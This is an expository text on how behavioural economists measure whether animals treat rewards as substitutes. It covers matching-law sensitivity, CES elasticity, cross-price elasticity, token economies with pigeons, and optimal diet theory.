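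In Baum's example of a typical pigeon, *s* is 0.8. When one key supplies four times as much food as the other, a pigeon with that sensitivity and no bias pecks it about three times as often, so the richer key gets 75 per cent of the pecks instead of the 80 per cent that strict matching requires. Baum calls this shortfall undermatching, and it is common. Bell-Garrison reports that sensitivity is normally below 1 on pairs of variable-interval schedules. Lobb and Davison (1975), in *Performance in concurrent interval schedules*, likewise found that the response ratios of five pigeons did not equal their reward ratios when both schedules were variable.

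A pigeon that undermatches loses very little food. With waits of 1 and 3 minutes, a pigeon whose *s* is 0.8 ends up spending about 70 per cent of its time on the richer key and collects 1.175 rewards a minute, compared with a maximum of 1.176. A real pigeon could hardly detect that difference, so these schedules give it almost no incentive to match exactly.

Maximising and matching predict nearly the same choices on two interval schedules, so such a pair is a poor test of whether pigeons are maximising or following some other rule that produces matching. *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) shows that the two rules predict the same behaviour only under a special condition. Researchers have tried to separate them by pairing an interval schedule with a ratio schedule.

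Sensitivity also varies with the procedure. Bell-Garrison describes an experiment with changeover delays of 0.15, 1.5 and 15 seconds on interval schedules, in which longer delays shifted the pigeons' pecks further towards the richer key. The food was the same throughout, so *s* can change without a change in how well one outcome replaces another.

### Ratio schedules that work like interval schedules

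The paired interval schedules described so far differ from the paired ratio schedules in two ways. They count time rather than pecks, and an option improves while the animal is away. Linked ratio schedules separate these features. They count pecks, but each peck advances the counters for both options, so each option improves while the animal pecks at the other. If red and green each require 30 pecks, a pigeon can make 28 on red and 2 on green, then collect a reward at each colour by pecking there.

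Suppose the linked requirements average 10 and 50 pecks. A pigeon that stays with the richer schedule earns about 10 payoffs per hundred pecks. If it also visits the poorer schedule now and then, it can earn nearly 12. Its pecks there also count towards the next payoff on the richer schedule.

MacDonall (1988), in *Concurrent variable-ratio schedules*, tested rats under two arrangements that differed only in how lever presses were counted. The rats responded almost exclusively on the richer schedule when each press counted only towards the current one. When each press counted towards both schedules, they divided their presses and time in line with the generalised matching law. Bell-Garrison reports sensitivities of 0.58 to 0.91 for the four rats' presses.

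Bell-Garrison ran linked ratio schedules with three pigeons and varied the changeover delay. The average requirements of each pair of schedules added up to 60 pecks, ranging from 30 and 30 to 10 and 50. With no delay, the pigeons usually divided their pecks and were somewhat more sensitive than strict matching predicts. A ten-second delay almost eliminated switching. In many sessions a pigeon stayed with whichever schedule the computer had started it on, or switched once to the richer one and stayed there. Like the walk between the two apple trees, a changeover delay can lead to exclusive preference even though the neglected option keeps improving.

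These experiments confirm that partial preference alone doesn't show that two outcomes are imperfect substitutes. To test whether an animal values variety, an experimenter can offer the two outcomes on independent ratio schedules and give the animal time to learn them. If the animal keeps choosing both, that is better evidence of imperfect substitutes, especially if the same animal settles on the richer schedule when both deliver the same food.

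## How is the degree of substitutability measured?

To measure how well one outcome can replace another, an experimenter has to vary how much work an animal must do for each and record how its choices change.

The encyclopedia entry *Substitutability* defines two goods as substitutes if consuming more of one lowers the marginal utility of the other (the value of a little more of it), and as complements if consuming more of one raises that marginal utility. Whether goods meet this definition depends on the scale used for value. An agent with *u* = *xy* and an agent with *u* = ln *x* + ln *y* rank all bundles in the same order and make the same choices, but *x* and *y* are complements for the first agent and independent for the second. Choices reveal only the ranking, so experimenters use measures based on prices instead.

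### The exponent on paired ratio schedules

Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, put rats on pairs of variable-ratio schedules and varied how many presses each lever required. They measured substitutability by how much the ratio of the rats' presses on the two levers changed when the ratio of required presses changed. Substitutability was highest when both levers delivered brain stimulation and lowest when one delivered food and the other water. Green and Freed argue that the generalised matching law explains more when it takes substitutability into account.

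The law, *B*₁/*B*₂ = *b*(*r*₁/*r*₂)^*s*, relates behaviour to the rewards an animal obtains. On ratio schedules those rewards depend on the behaviour itself, since *r*₁ = *B*₁/*v*₁ and *r*₂ = *B*₂/*v*₂. Putting these into the law gives

*B*₁/*B*₂ = *b* (*B*₁/*B*₂)^*s* (*v*₂/*v*₁)^*s*,

and collecting the behaviour terms on the left leaves

*B*₁/*B*₂ = *b*^(1/(1−*s*)) (*v*₂/*v*₁)^(*s*/(1−*s*)).

Rachlin, Kagel and Battalio (1980) compared matching with maximising. Prelec (1982) objected that they had let rewards depend on behaviour in the maximising model but not in the matching model.

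A CES maximiser behaves in exactly the way the formula describes. At its best bundle, the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio:

(*a*/(1 − *a*)) (*r*₁/*r*₂)^(ρ−1) = *v*₁/*v*₂.

Multiply both sides by *r*₁/*r*₂. The right-hand side becomes *v*₁*r*₁/(*v*₂*r*₂), which is *B*₁/*B*₂, because each reward costs *v* presses. The result is

*B*₁/*B*₂ = (*a*/(1 − *a*)) (*r*₁/*r*₂)^ρ.

This is the generalised matching law with *s* = ρ and *b* = *a*/(1 − *a*), so σ = 1/(1 − *s*).

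The table gives the choices of an agent with no bias (*b* = 1) when one option costs twice as much as the other.

| *s* | σ | Share of behaviour on the cheaper option | Share of rewards from the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 41% | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | ∞ | 100% | 100% |

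At *s* = 0, the relative price has no effect on how the agent divides its behaviour, which is the usual test for independent rewards. If *s* is negative, the agent works harder for whichever option has become more expensive, a pattern Green and Rachlin call "anti-matching". *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (2025) illustrates this with pasta and sauce. If pasta doubles in price and sauce halves, someone who wants them in the same proportions as before must spend a larger share of their money on pasta.

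An experimenter who plots the behaviour ratio against the reward ratio on logarithmic axes gets a slope of *s*. Plotting it against the price ratio *v*₂/*v*₁ instead, also on logarithmic axes, gives a slope of *s*/(1 − *s*), or σ − 1. The two slopes are easy to confuse, but a slope of 1 means perfect substitutes (*s* = 1) on the first graph and only *s* = 0.5 on the second.

The experimenter also needs to test more than one price ratio. A rat that gives 67 per cent of its presses to an option at half the price may have *s* = 0.5 and no bias, or it may equally have *s* = 0 and a bias of 2, in which case it would divide its presses the same way at any price.

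### Why identical food can score below 1

Pigeons commonly undermatch on interval schedules even when both keys deliver the same grain. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports that sensitivity (*s*) in animal experiments is usually about 0.8. If *s* measured substitutability in the pigeon experiments, a value of 0.8 would mean that grain from the left key was an imperfect substitute for grain from the right, with σ = 5.

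Part of the problem is that *s* doesn't equal ρ on interval schedules, even for a perfect maximiser. As the previous section showed, spending slightly more time at a key adds rewards in proportion to (*r*/*B*)². A CES maximiser weights this gain by the marginal value of the reward and makes the result equal at both keys. If its bouts at the two keys are of similar length, its choices satisfy

*B*₁/*B*₂ = √(*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*r*₁/*r*₂)^((1+ρ)/2).

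Perfect substitutes still give an exponent of 1, but ρ = 0 now gives 0.5. Mild complements with ρ = −0.5 give 0.25, so an experimenter who assumed that *s* = ρ would mistake them for substitutes.

This doesn't explain a value of 0.8 for identical food, because the formula gives 1 when ρ = 1. Frequent switching and imperfect discrimination between the schedules are possible causes. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* uses the same kind of test to measure whether rats can distinguish rewards of different sizes. Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a small region deep in the brain, undermatched less than the comparison rats. The researchers took this as a sign that the damaged rats discriminated between reward sizes at least as well as the others. It seems unlikely that the damage had instead made one reward a better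 substitute for the other.

Ratio schedules avoid the mathematical problem, but the animal's errors can still distort the estimate of *s*. Suppose a rat regards two rewards as identical but mistakenly makes 2 per cent of its presses on the lever that requires twice as many presses per reward. The formula then gives *s* = 0.85. The size of such errors may also depend on the reward. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, found that rats discriminated between frequencies of brain stimulation better than between numbers of sugar pellets, and preferred the larger reward more consistently when it was brain stimulation. Easier discrimination may therefore partly explain the high score that Green and Rachlin obtained with stimulation on both levers.

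An experimenter can allow for this by first testing each reward against itself. If *s* is 0.85 for food against food and 0.2 for food against water, errors of the usual size are unlikely to explain the difference. They are even less likely to explain a negative *s*, because random presses pull choices towards an even split and *s* towards zero.

### Cross-price elasticity

Another approach is to fix the price of one outcome, B, raise the price of the other, A, and measure how much B the agent consumes. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption of B when the price of A rises by one per cent. It is positive for substitutes, negative for complements and zero for independent outcomes. In one experiment with rats, the elasticity between cocaine and the company of another rat was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which indicates that they are partial substitutes.

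The elasticity usually changes along the curve, so Hursh and Roma fit an equation to the whole of it:

log *Q*_B = log *Q*_alone + *I* e^(−β*C*_A).

*Q*_B is the consumption of B, and *C*_A is the price of A. *Q*_alone is the consumption of B when A is so expensive that the agent takes none of it. The interaction constant *I* is log *Q*_B minus log *Q*_alone when A is free. A negative *I* means the agent takes less B when A is cheap, so B is a substitute for A. A positive *I* means B is a complement. β determines how quickly the effect fades as A becomes more expensive. The printed equation has *Q*_B on the left instead of its logarithm, but this must be a misprint, since the equation as printed could make consumption negative.

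In an example from Hursh and Roma, people pressed levers for two opioids. The number of presses required for methadone rose in steps from 30 to 512, while the number for hydromorphone stayed the same. People took some hydromorphone even when methadone required only 30 presses, and took more as that number rose, but they never gave up methadone entirely. The fitted *I* was −3. For alcohol and cigarettes, which were complements, the values were 0.5 and 0.6.

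If the logarithms are to base 10, *I* = −3 implies that people would take only a thousandth of *Q*_alone if methadone were free. But methadone always required at least 30 presses in the experiment, so this is an extrapolation, and its size depends on β. Comparing *I* between experiments without also comparing β can therefore mislead.

A single elasticity can be misleading too. The equation implies an elasticity of

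−2.3 *I* β*C*_A e^(−β*C*_A).

If *I* = −3 and β = 0.01, the elasticity is 1.5 when A requires 30 presses, 2.5 at 100 and 0.2 at 512. An experimenter who tested only high press requirements would think the outcomes were almost independent.

Consumption of B has to be measured directly, because its share of choices can rise without any substitution. The 2025 review describes rats that chose between heroin and saccharin, a sweetener. When the number of lever presses required for saccharin rose from 1 to 32, heroin's share of choices rose from about 30 to 70 per cent. But when the rats could get only one of the rewards at a time, they took about 14 doses of heroin at 1 press each and 6 of saccharin at 32, which also gives heroin a 70 per cent share, without any substitution. Saccharin's share of lever presses rose from about 70 to over 90 per cent, so the rewards would look like complements if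 judged only by the sign of *s*. These rats had no fixed budget of presses, so they could work harder for saccharin without having fewer presses left for heroin.

### Compensating for changes in income

Raising the price of one outcome makes it more expensive relative to another and reduces how much the agent's budget can buy overall. Two outcomes are gross substitutes if, with the budget unchanged, raising the price of one increases consumption of the other, and gross complements if it reduces consumption of the other. Net substitutes and net complements are defined in the same way, except that the agent also receives enough extra income to remain as well off as before the price rise.

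The ordinary and compensated cross-price elasticities can have opposite signs. If a CES consumer spends a share *k* of its budget on the outcome whose price changes, the ordinary elasticity is (σ − 1)*k* and the compensated one is σ*k*. When σ = 0.5 and the consumer spends equally on the two outcomes, these are −0.25 and 0.25, so the outcomes are gross complements but net substitutes.

The formula also shows that two pairs of outcomes can have the same elasticity but different degrees of substitutability. An ordinary elasticity of 0.3 implies σ = 4 if the agent spends a tenth of its budget on the outcome whose price changes, but only σ = 1.5 if it spends six-tenths.

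Kagel and colleagues measured both ordinary and compensated demand in animals. Essential commodities were gross complements, while nonessential ones were independent or gross substitutes. This is probably because an animal that has to maintain its supply of an essential commodity spends more on it when its price rises, leaving less for everything else.

To compensate an animal for a change in the number of responses each reward requires, an experimenter can adjust its total budget of responses. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes a procedure in which rats had, for example, 360 lever presses to divide between two rewards that initially required 12 presses each. Suppose a rat takes 15 of each. The experimenter then lowers one requirement to 6 presses and raises the other to 24. Taking 15 of each now requires 15 × 6 + 15 × 24 = 450 presses,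 so the experimenter increases the budget to 450.

If the rat still takes 15 of each, it is treating the rewards as perfect complements. A rat with σ = 2 and equal weights would average 60 of the cheaper reward and 3.75 of the other.

The second rat is now much better off. It would need only 288 presses to do as well as it did originally, but the experimenter can't calculate that figure without knowing the rat's preferences. The extra presses don't affect the proportions a CES agent chooses, but they could affect those of a real animal, especially after a large price change. For instance, baboons offered food and heroin cut back on heroin much more than on food when they could make fewer choices a day.

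With only two rewards, an agent that loses some of one must get more of the other to remain as well off, so the two can't be net complements. Experimenters who use this method therefore call two rewards complements if, instead, the animal gives a larger share of its presses to the one that now takes more presses per unit relative to the other. For a CES agent, this happens when σ is below 1. The usual procedure lowers the number of presses per unit for one reward and raises it for the other at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more.

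### Measurements change with price and need

A CES agent's proportions depend only on relative prices, so multiplying both prices by the same number should leave them unchanged. In *Concurrent nonindependent fixed‐ratio schedules of alcohol self‐administration*, five monkeys could respond for drinks containing 8 or 16 per cent alcohol, with the same response requirement for both. They initially responded more for the weaker drink. As the requirement rose, all five shifted towards the stronger one, and four came to respond more for it. Those four returned to the weaker drink when the requirement fell. No fixed pair of *s* and *b* can describe these shifts, because the relative price never changed.

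Allen (1981), in *On the exponent in the "generalized" matching equation*, gives a mathematical reason for using a constant exponent. If behaviour ratios differ from reward ratios consistently across all pairs of reward rates, the two ratios must be related by a power function. Experiments must test whether animals are that consistent. Economists also like a constant elasticity for practical reasons. Matsuyama, in *Non-CES Aggregators*, remarks that the CES function has many "knife-edge" properties that keep analysis tractable.

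*On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal, 1998) describes an experiment in which depleting rats of sodium greatly increased the value of salt solution to them, without any observable change in the value of brain stimulation. The depletion might change only the weight on salt solution, and hence *b*, or it might also change *s*. To find out, an experimenter would have to test several price ratios before and after the depletion.

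Access to a reward outside the session also affects the results. Hursh and Roma describe a monkey that worked for food for twelve hours at a time. When it could get food for little work afterwards, its demand during the working period became much more sensitive to the amount of work required, because the later food could partly replace the food it was working for. The timing of choices within a session can also matter. Many experiments with rats leave eight to ten minutes between choices, which reduces the effect of one reward on demand for the other, so the two rewards may appear more independent than they would if the rat could alternate freely.

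Hursh and Roma accept that elasticity depends on the animal and its surroundings and is not an inherent property of a reward. An estimate of *s* or σ is still useful as long as it is reported with the prices, the animal's level of deprivation and its access to the rewards outside the session.

### Is the explanation circular?

If an experimenter infers that two outcomes are poor substitutes because a rat chose both, the experimenter can't then use poor substitutability to explain the rat's choices. Some of the researchers who brought these ideas into psychology recognised this circularity. In *On the tautology of the matching law*, Rachlin (1971) argued that the generalised matching law follows from the assumption that only the schedules constrain an animal's choices. If so, no experiment can test the law, and its value lies in setting out what choice experiments assume. Rachlin and colleagues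 similarly described demand theory as more a definition of psychological utility than a psychological theory.

The danger is greatest when the value function can change along with the payoffs. In the derivation above, strict matching corresponds to perfect substitutes, with ρ = 1. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* instead obtains the matching law from a Cobb–Douglas function, the CES case with σ = 1, by setting the weight on each sugar equal to the return from it. A researcher who can reset the weights whenever the returns change can make almost any division of choices look optimal afterwards.

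The reasoning is not circular if the experimenter estimates the parameters once and then uses them to predict new choices, because those predictions can be wrong. Suppose a rat gives 67 per cent of its presses to an option when it requires half as many presses per reward as the other, and 33 per cent when it requires twice as many. Those results imply *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, so the rat should give the option 80 per cent of its presses when it requires a quarter as many per reward. If the rat is also a CES maximiser, moving the same rewards to interval schedules should produce an exponent of 0.75.

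Compensated price changes allow a test that doesn't depend on any particular value function. Suppose the rat that took 15 of each reward at 12 presses apiece now has 450 presses at the new prices, and takes 11 of the cheaper reward and 16 of the more expensive one. That bundle would have required 324 presses at the original prices, so the rat could have had it then but chose 15 of each. At the new prices it could still have 15 of each, but it chooses the other bundle. If the rat did this reliably, no fixed preferences in which more of either reward is better could account for its choices, whatever the value of σ.

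## What do animals choose when the options pay different rewards?

In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) offered rats two pairs of goods. One pair was root beer and Tom Collins mix, a sweet lemon mixer for cocktails, which are similar enough that a rat might drink only the one with the lower price. The other was food and water, and a rat can't live on either alone. When they changed the prices, they also adjusted the rat's budget so that it could still buy what it had been taking.

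The rats took more of whatever had become cheaper and less of whatever had become more expensive. In *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, Kagel and Battalio (1980) describe one root beer drinker whose consumption changed with the relative price, but returned only part of the way to its earlier level when they restored the original price. The difference was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, and Kagel and Battalio suspect that the rat had formed a habit. At other times, animals took more of a newly cheap good at first than they did later. An estimate of how well one drink replaces another may therefore depend on what the rat drank earlier and how long the experimenter waits before measuring.

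Hungry and thirsty rats choosing between food and water behaved more strangely. After large price changes, they consistently spent less than their full budget and lost a lot of weight, even though the adjusted budget still covered the amounts of food and water they had been taking before. Kagel and Battalio remark that nothing in economic theory would have led them to expect this. One possible explanation is that thirsty rats eat less dry food, so a rat that buys too little water may also stop working for food. Even if that is the cause, it is hard to see these rats as maximising anything they valued.

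### What a fixed budget does to essential goods

The same group's 1981 finding that essential goods are gross complements is less informative than it looks, because whether a rat drinks less when food requires more work depends on how far it cuts back on food. Suppose a rat has 300 presses a day, with 10 required for a pellet and 5 for a sip of water, and it takes 20 of each. The requirement for a pellet then rises to 12 presses. If the rat cuts back only to 19 pellets, it uses 228 presses on food instead of 200 and has enough left for 14 sips. If it cuts back to 16 pellets, it uses 192 presses on food and has enough left for 21 sips.

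When the price of a good rises, a rat that can't easily cut back on it spends more on it and has less left for other goods. Kagel and colleagues could therefore have found gross complements even if their animals didn't particularly want the two goods together.

Rats need water to go with dry food, but experiments that don't fix the budget give better evidence of this. Even then, the result can depend on the method. Rachlin and Krasnoff (1983), in *Eating and Drinking*, found that eating and drinking could partly replace each other in rats. This need not contradict the other results, because the same two goods can be gross complements and net substitutes.

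### Brain stimulation as a substitute for food and water

Food and water were the poorest substitutes for each other in Green and Rachlin's experiment, but brain stimulation could replace either of them. When the relative number of presses required for a reward on each lever changed, the rats shifted their presses about as much with stimulation on one lever and food or water on the other as with stimulation on both.

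This is puzzling, because two rewards that are both perfect substitutes for a third should be perfect substitutes for each other. If a burst of stimulation is always worth two food pellets and always worth three sips of water, two pellets must always be worth three sips. No single value function with fixed rates of trade can make stimulation a perfect substitute for both food and water if food and water are poor substitutes for each other. Either the substitution was only approximate, or the rates would have changed under conditions the experiment didn't cover.

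One such condition is that the animal must live on what it gets in the session. Shizgal describes stimulation as highly substitutable for food and water in an open economy, where animals also get food or water outside the session, so their survival doesn't depend on what they choose in it. Hursh and Roma report that animals adjust in radically different ways in a closed economy, where they have no outside source, especially when the reward is a necessity. Madden, Smethells and colleagues (2007), in *Tests of Behavioral-Economic Assessments of Relative Reinforcer Efficacy*, cite a finding that rats preferred stimulation to food when both took little work to get, but preferred food once both took a lot.

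Shizgal also proposes that stimulation is so versatile because it gives the brain usable information about the rate, delay and intensity of a reward, but not about its amount or kind. If so, nothing in the signal marks it as food or water, and a rat might treat it as a replacement for either. Food and water also affect the body in ways that stimulation does not, and these effects would matter more as a rat became hungrier or thirstier.

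### Tokens that buy either good

A token can replace both food and water because the animal can exchange it for either. In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues used small lamps as tokens. A pigeon pecked one key to light the lamps, up to twelve, and another to start a period in which it could exchange them. It could exchange green tokens for food, red ones for water, and white ones, the general tokens, for either. Six pigeons took part across the experiments.

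In *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg report that pigeons short of food produced roughly equal numbers of food tokens and general tokens when each token required one peck. As food tokens required more pecks, the pigeons produced substantially more general tokens. General tokens also replaced water tokens when water was scarce, though to a lesser degree. An ideal maximiser that saw the tokens as equivalent would have stopped producing food tokens as soon as they required more pecks than general tokens, but Tan and Hackenberg describe a gradual decline.

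DeFulio and colleagues also found that when the number of pecks needed to earn one type of token changed, pigeons often produced more of both food and water tokens or fewer of both. The pigeons had no fixed budget of pecks, so this is better evidence that food and water are complements than the studies with fixed budgets provide. But in each condition the experimenters restricted only one of the two goods and made the other freely available in the pigeons' living quarters, which would tend to weaken any interaction between them.

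Tan and Hackenberg therefore ran their choice tests in a closed economy, with six new pigeons that had to earn all their food and water during the sessions. They offered two types of token at a time, always requiring the same number of pecks for each, and raised that number in steps from one towards 1,500. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) later used a closed economy too, in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*.

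The table gives the average peak price for each token, the price at which the pigeons pecked most to earn it. Pigeons respond to a price rise by pecking more until the price reaches this peak, and by pecking less beyond it. To compare goods that pigeons consume in different quantities, Tan and Hackenberg express price as the number of pecks needed to earn 1 per cent of what the pigeon took at one peck per token.

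| Tokens on offer | Peak price, specific tokens | Peak price, general tokens | Main use of general tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | Food 286, water 88 | not offered | not offered |
| Food and general | Food 240 | 55 | Water |
| Water and general | Water 58 | 237 | Food |

The pigeons worked about as hard for general tokens as for whichever good they mainly bought with them. The peak price of a general token was close to that of a water token when food tokens were also available, and more than four times as high when water tokens were available instead.

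The pigeons produced food tokens even though a general token took no more pecks to earn and could be exchanged for water as well as food. Exchanging a general token took one extra peck, to choose between food and water, so the way to get both goods with the fewest pecks was to use food tokens for food and general tokens only for water. The pigeons mostly did this, with exceptions only when tokens took few pecks to earn. They were close to exclusive in how they obtained each good, but still divided their pecks between the two goods. The division was uneven, since they strongly preferred food tokens whenever these were available.

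### Grains that differ only in bias

Pigeons can prefer one grain to another and still treat the two as good substitutes. Miller (1976), in *Matching-Based Hedonic Scaling in the Pigeon*, offered pigeons different grains on two interval schedules. Their preferences affected only bias, the constant *b* in the generalised matching law, and did not lower their sensitivity to how often each key delivered grain. Hollard and Davison (1971), in *Preference for Qualitatively Different Reinforcers*, found the same pattern with three pigeons that could get food from one key and brain stimulation from the other.

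We would expect a constant bias from perfect substitutes that aren't worth the same per unit, like the large and small bags of tortilla chips. If a pigeon values a mouthful of wheat one and a half times as much as a mouthful of another grain, its choices will be biased towards wheat at every combination of schedules.

However, interval schedules are poor at detecting imperfect substitutes. A CES maximiser with σ = 2.5 should have an exponent of 0.8 on interval schedules, which is also typical of pigeons working for identical grain on both keys. On ratio schedules, the same animal would give only 74 per cent of its responses to an option that required half as many responses per reward, whereas it would give all of them if the rewards were perfect substitutes. Miller's grains and Hollard and Davison's rewards could therefore be moderately imperfect substitutes without the difference being obvious.

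Sensitivity can also differ between animals choosing between the same two foods. Ten lean and ten obese Zucker rats, a strain used to study obesity, pressed levers for sucrose and carrot pellets on pairs of interval schedules. In some pairs, one schedule delivered pellets five times as often as the other, and in the rest, both delivered them equally often. All the rats were biased towards sucrose, but the obese rats were more sensitive to the rates of reward and earned more pellets overall. They may have cared less about variety, or they may have followed the schedules more closely because they cared more about food, but we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

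### Partial substitutes among foods

Including identical food in a comparison makes intermediate degrees of substitution easier to see. In one experiment, six rats could get mixed-diet pellets in one compartment for 1, 6, 11 or 16 presses. A second compartment offered the same pellets for 8 presses, sucrose pellets for 8 presses, or no food. As the number of presses required in the first compartment rose, the rats obtained fewer pellets there in all three conditions. The overall decline was largest when the second compartment offered the same pellets, smaller when it offered sucrose, and smallest when it offered nothing.

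Ignoring the effort of moving between compartments, a perfect maximiser would take identical pellets only from the first compartment when it required 1 or 6 presses, and only from the second when the first required 11 or 16. The change should be more gradual with sucrose, because sucrose can't replace everything in a mixed diet. The results follow the predicted order, but a difference between average declines is weaker evidence than a sudden switch at 8 presses would be.

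Freed and Green (1998), in *A behavioral economic analysis of fat appetite in rats*, tested which liquids rats would substitute for a corn oil solution. After a compensated rise in the price of corn oil, the rats drank much less of it and considerably more of a sucrose, saccharin or mineral oil solution. They did not substitute plain water, so thirst can't account for the result. Saccharin is sweet but provides no energy, and mineral oil is oily but indigestible, so an alternative evidently didn't need to match both the taste and the calories of corn oil to replace some of it.

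Calories matter more when the animal depends on the food. In experiments on demand for ordinary food, rats with access to sucrose ate less food, and their total calorie intake stayed fairly constant. Monkeys that drank saccharin did not eat less food. Yet neither sweetener changed how steeply food consumption fell as food took more work to obtain. Sucrose reduced the amount of food that rats needed, but they still worked harder for that smaller amount when more work was required. Sucrose would count as a substitute for food if judged only by the drop in food intake, but might count as independent if judged only by the slope of demand.

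Access to a substitute also makes it harder to predict an animal's choices from its behavior with only one reward. In their first 2007 study, Madden and colleagues measured how much food and how much fat rats consumed when each was the only reward available. When both were available, these amounts predicted the rats' preferences no better than chance. Madden, Smethells and colleagues (2007) repeated the procedure with food and water in *Tests of Behavioral-Economic Assessments of Relative Reinforcer Efficacy II*, and the amounts consumed alone predicted choice significantly better than chance.

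The difference makes sense if food and fat are partial substitutes and food and water are strong complements. A rat that has eaten fat needs fewer calories from food, so how much food it takes when food is the only reward doesn't reliably predict how much it will take when fat is also available. Water doesn't satisfy hunger, so a rat with access to water still needs food. Madden and colleagues note that earlier exceptions to this kind of prediction also involved substitutes.

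The rats' preference between food and fat also changed with price. Madden and colleagues explain this by diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a reward tends to add less value than the one before. At low prices, a rat may already have plenty of one reward and so choose the other. At high prices, it has little of either, and the reward it would miss more can become the better choice.

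How hard an animal will work for a single reward is a similarly limited predictor of its choices. Tan and Hackenberg point out that Madden and colleagues' rats would make more responses per reward for food than for water, but did not show a corresponding preference for food when both were available. A rat that will press a lever hundreds of times for its first pellet may still want water after eating it.

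### Sugar can replace running, but running does not replace sugar

Rats will press a lever for a chance to run in a wheel, even though running provides no food. *High runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet taste reward* (Thompson, 2018) cites work by Belke and colleagues (2006) in which sucrose partly replaced wheel running, but running did not replace sucrose. Thompson describes the animals as male Wistar rats, which Belke and colleagues used in one experiment, but their test of substitutability used ten female Long-Evans rats on pairs of variable-ratio schedules.

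Belke and colleagues also tested sucrose against sucrose and running against running. In both tests, the rats shifted from the option that took more work to the one that took less. Running's failure to replace sucrose therefore can't be explained by rats not noticing how much work each option took or being unable to learn the procedure.

One-way substitution, in which sucrose replaces running but running doesn't replace sucrose, can still be consistent with maximising. Suppose a rat has a limited number of presses and always uses the same number on sucrose, even when each sucrose reward requires more of them. It then has as many left for running as before, so the amount of running doesn't change. If running requires more presses instead, and the rat uses fewer on running in total, it has more left for sucrose.

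Compensated price changes would test this explanation. If the changes are small, a maximiser with fixed preferences must take as many extra units of sucrose when running requires one more press per unit as it takes extra units of running when sucrose requires one more press per unit. If substitution remained one-way under those conditions, fixed preferences could not explain it.

### Few animals and few prices

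These experiments support the predicted order, from close substitution between similar drinks or equivalent tokens, through partial substitution between different foods, to complementarity between food and water. They don't establish that partial preference changes smoothly with σ. The studies used different schedules, prices and levels of deprivation, so differences between their results may not be due to the rewards. Green and Rachlin's comparison is more convincing because it tested several pairs of rewards with the same procedure, and Belke and colleagues' comparison includes each reward paired with itself.

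The samples are also small. Kagel and Battalio defend using two to four animals by pointing out that each animal serves as its own control over many sessions. Animals of the same strain also share much of their genetic and environmental history, and the results have usually held up when researchers repeated the experiments. This defence is reasonable for the claim that rats drink less root beer when it takes more work to get.

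Agreement among a few animals is weaker evidence for a detailed ranking of rewards than for a large difference. If two pairs of rewards are equally substitutable on average, but each animal happens to score one pair higher than the other, three animals would all score the same pair higher by chance one time in four, and six animals would do so one time in 32. With six pigeons, a large difference such as that between food and water tokens is credible, especially when every bird shows it. A handful of animals isn't enough to reliably place fat above sucrose, or one grain above another, on a scale of substitutability.

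To distinguish a taste for variety from simple mistakes, an experimenter would need to test the same animals on pairs of identical, similar and very different rewards. For each pair, the experimenter would need to vary widely how many responses a unit of one reward requires relative to a unit of the other. Testing more animals wouldn't make up for testing too few of these ratios.

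## Why do foraging animals show partial preferences?

A bird that comes across a small insect while looking for large ones can eat it or keep searching. Early optimal diet theory assumes that the bird is trying to gain energy as fast as possible, and predicts that it will either always eat the small insects or never eat them. But real foragers often eat some and leave others.

### The all-or-nothing rule

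Suppose a forager meets two types of prey one at a time, at random. For each type, let *E* be the energy in one item, *h* the handling time (how long it takes to catch and eat one), and *λ* the number of items the forager meets per second of searching. The richer prey, type 1, yields more energy per second of handling than the poorer prey, type 2.

For each second of searching, a forager that eats only the richer prey gains *λ*₁*E*₁ on average and spends another *λ*₁*h*₁ seconds on handling. It therefore gains energy at the rate

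*R* = *λ*₁*E*₁ / (1 + *λ*₁*h*₁).

Eating a poorer item brings in *E*₂ but takes *h*₂ seconds, during which the forager could have gained *Rh*₂ by searching for richer prey. It should eat the poorer item only if

*E*₂/*h*₂ > *λ*₁*E*₁ / (1 + *λ*₁*h*₁).

Suppose the richer prey provides 10 units of energy (*E*₁), the poorer prey provides 3 (*E*₂), and each takes 5 seconds to handle. The poorer prey then yields 0.60 units per second of handling. If the forager meets a richer item every 10 seconds of searching on average (*λ*₁ = 0.1), it can gain 0.67 units a second by eating only the richer prey, so it should always refuse the poorer prey. If it meets one only every 20 seconds (*λ*₁ = 0.05), it gains 0.40 units a second from the richer prey alone, so it should always eat the poorer prey too.

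The abundance of the poorer prey, *λ*₂, doesn't appear in the rule. However common these prey are, each one takes more time than its reward justifies whenever *R* is above 0.60.

Eating only some of them doesn't help either. If the forager eats a proportion *p* of the poorer prey it meets, its rate is

*R*(*p*) = (*λ*₁*E*₁ + *pλ*₂*E*₂) / (1 + *λ*₁*h*₁ + *pλ*₂*h*₂).

The intake rate either only rises or only falls as *p*, the fraction of poorer prey eaten, increases. If each type turns up every 10 seconds, the rate is 0.667 when the forager refuses all the poorer prey, 0.657 when it eats half of them and 0.650 when it eats them all. The best choice switches between eating all the poorer prey and refusing them all when *λ*₁ is about 0.086. Křivan (2010) notes in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging* that exactly at this threshold, every value of *p* gives the same intake.

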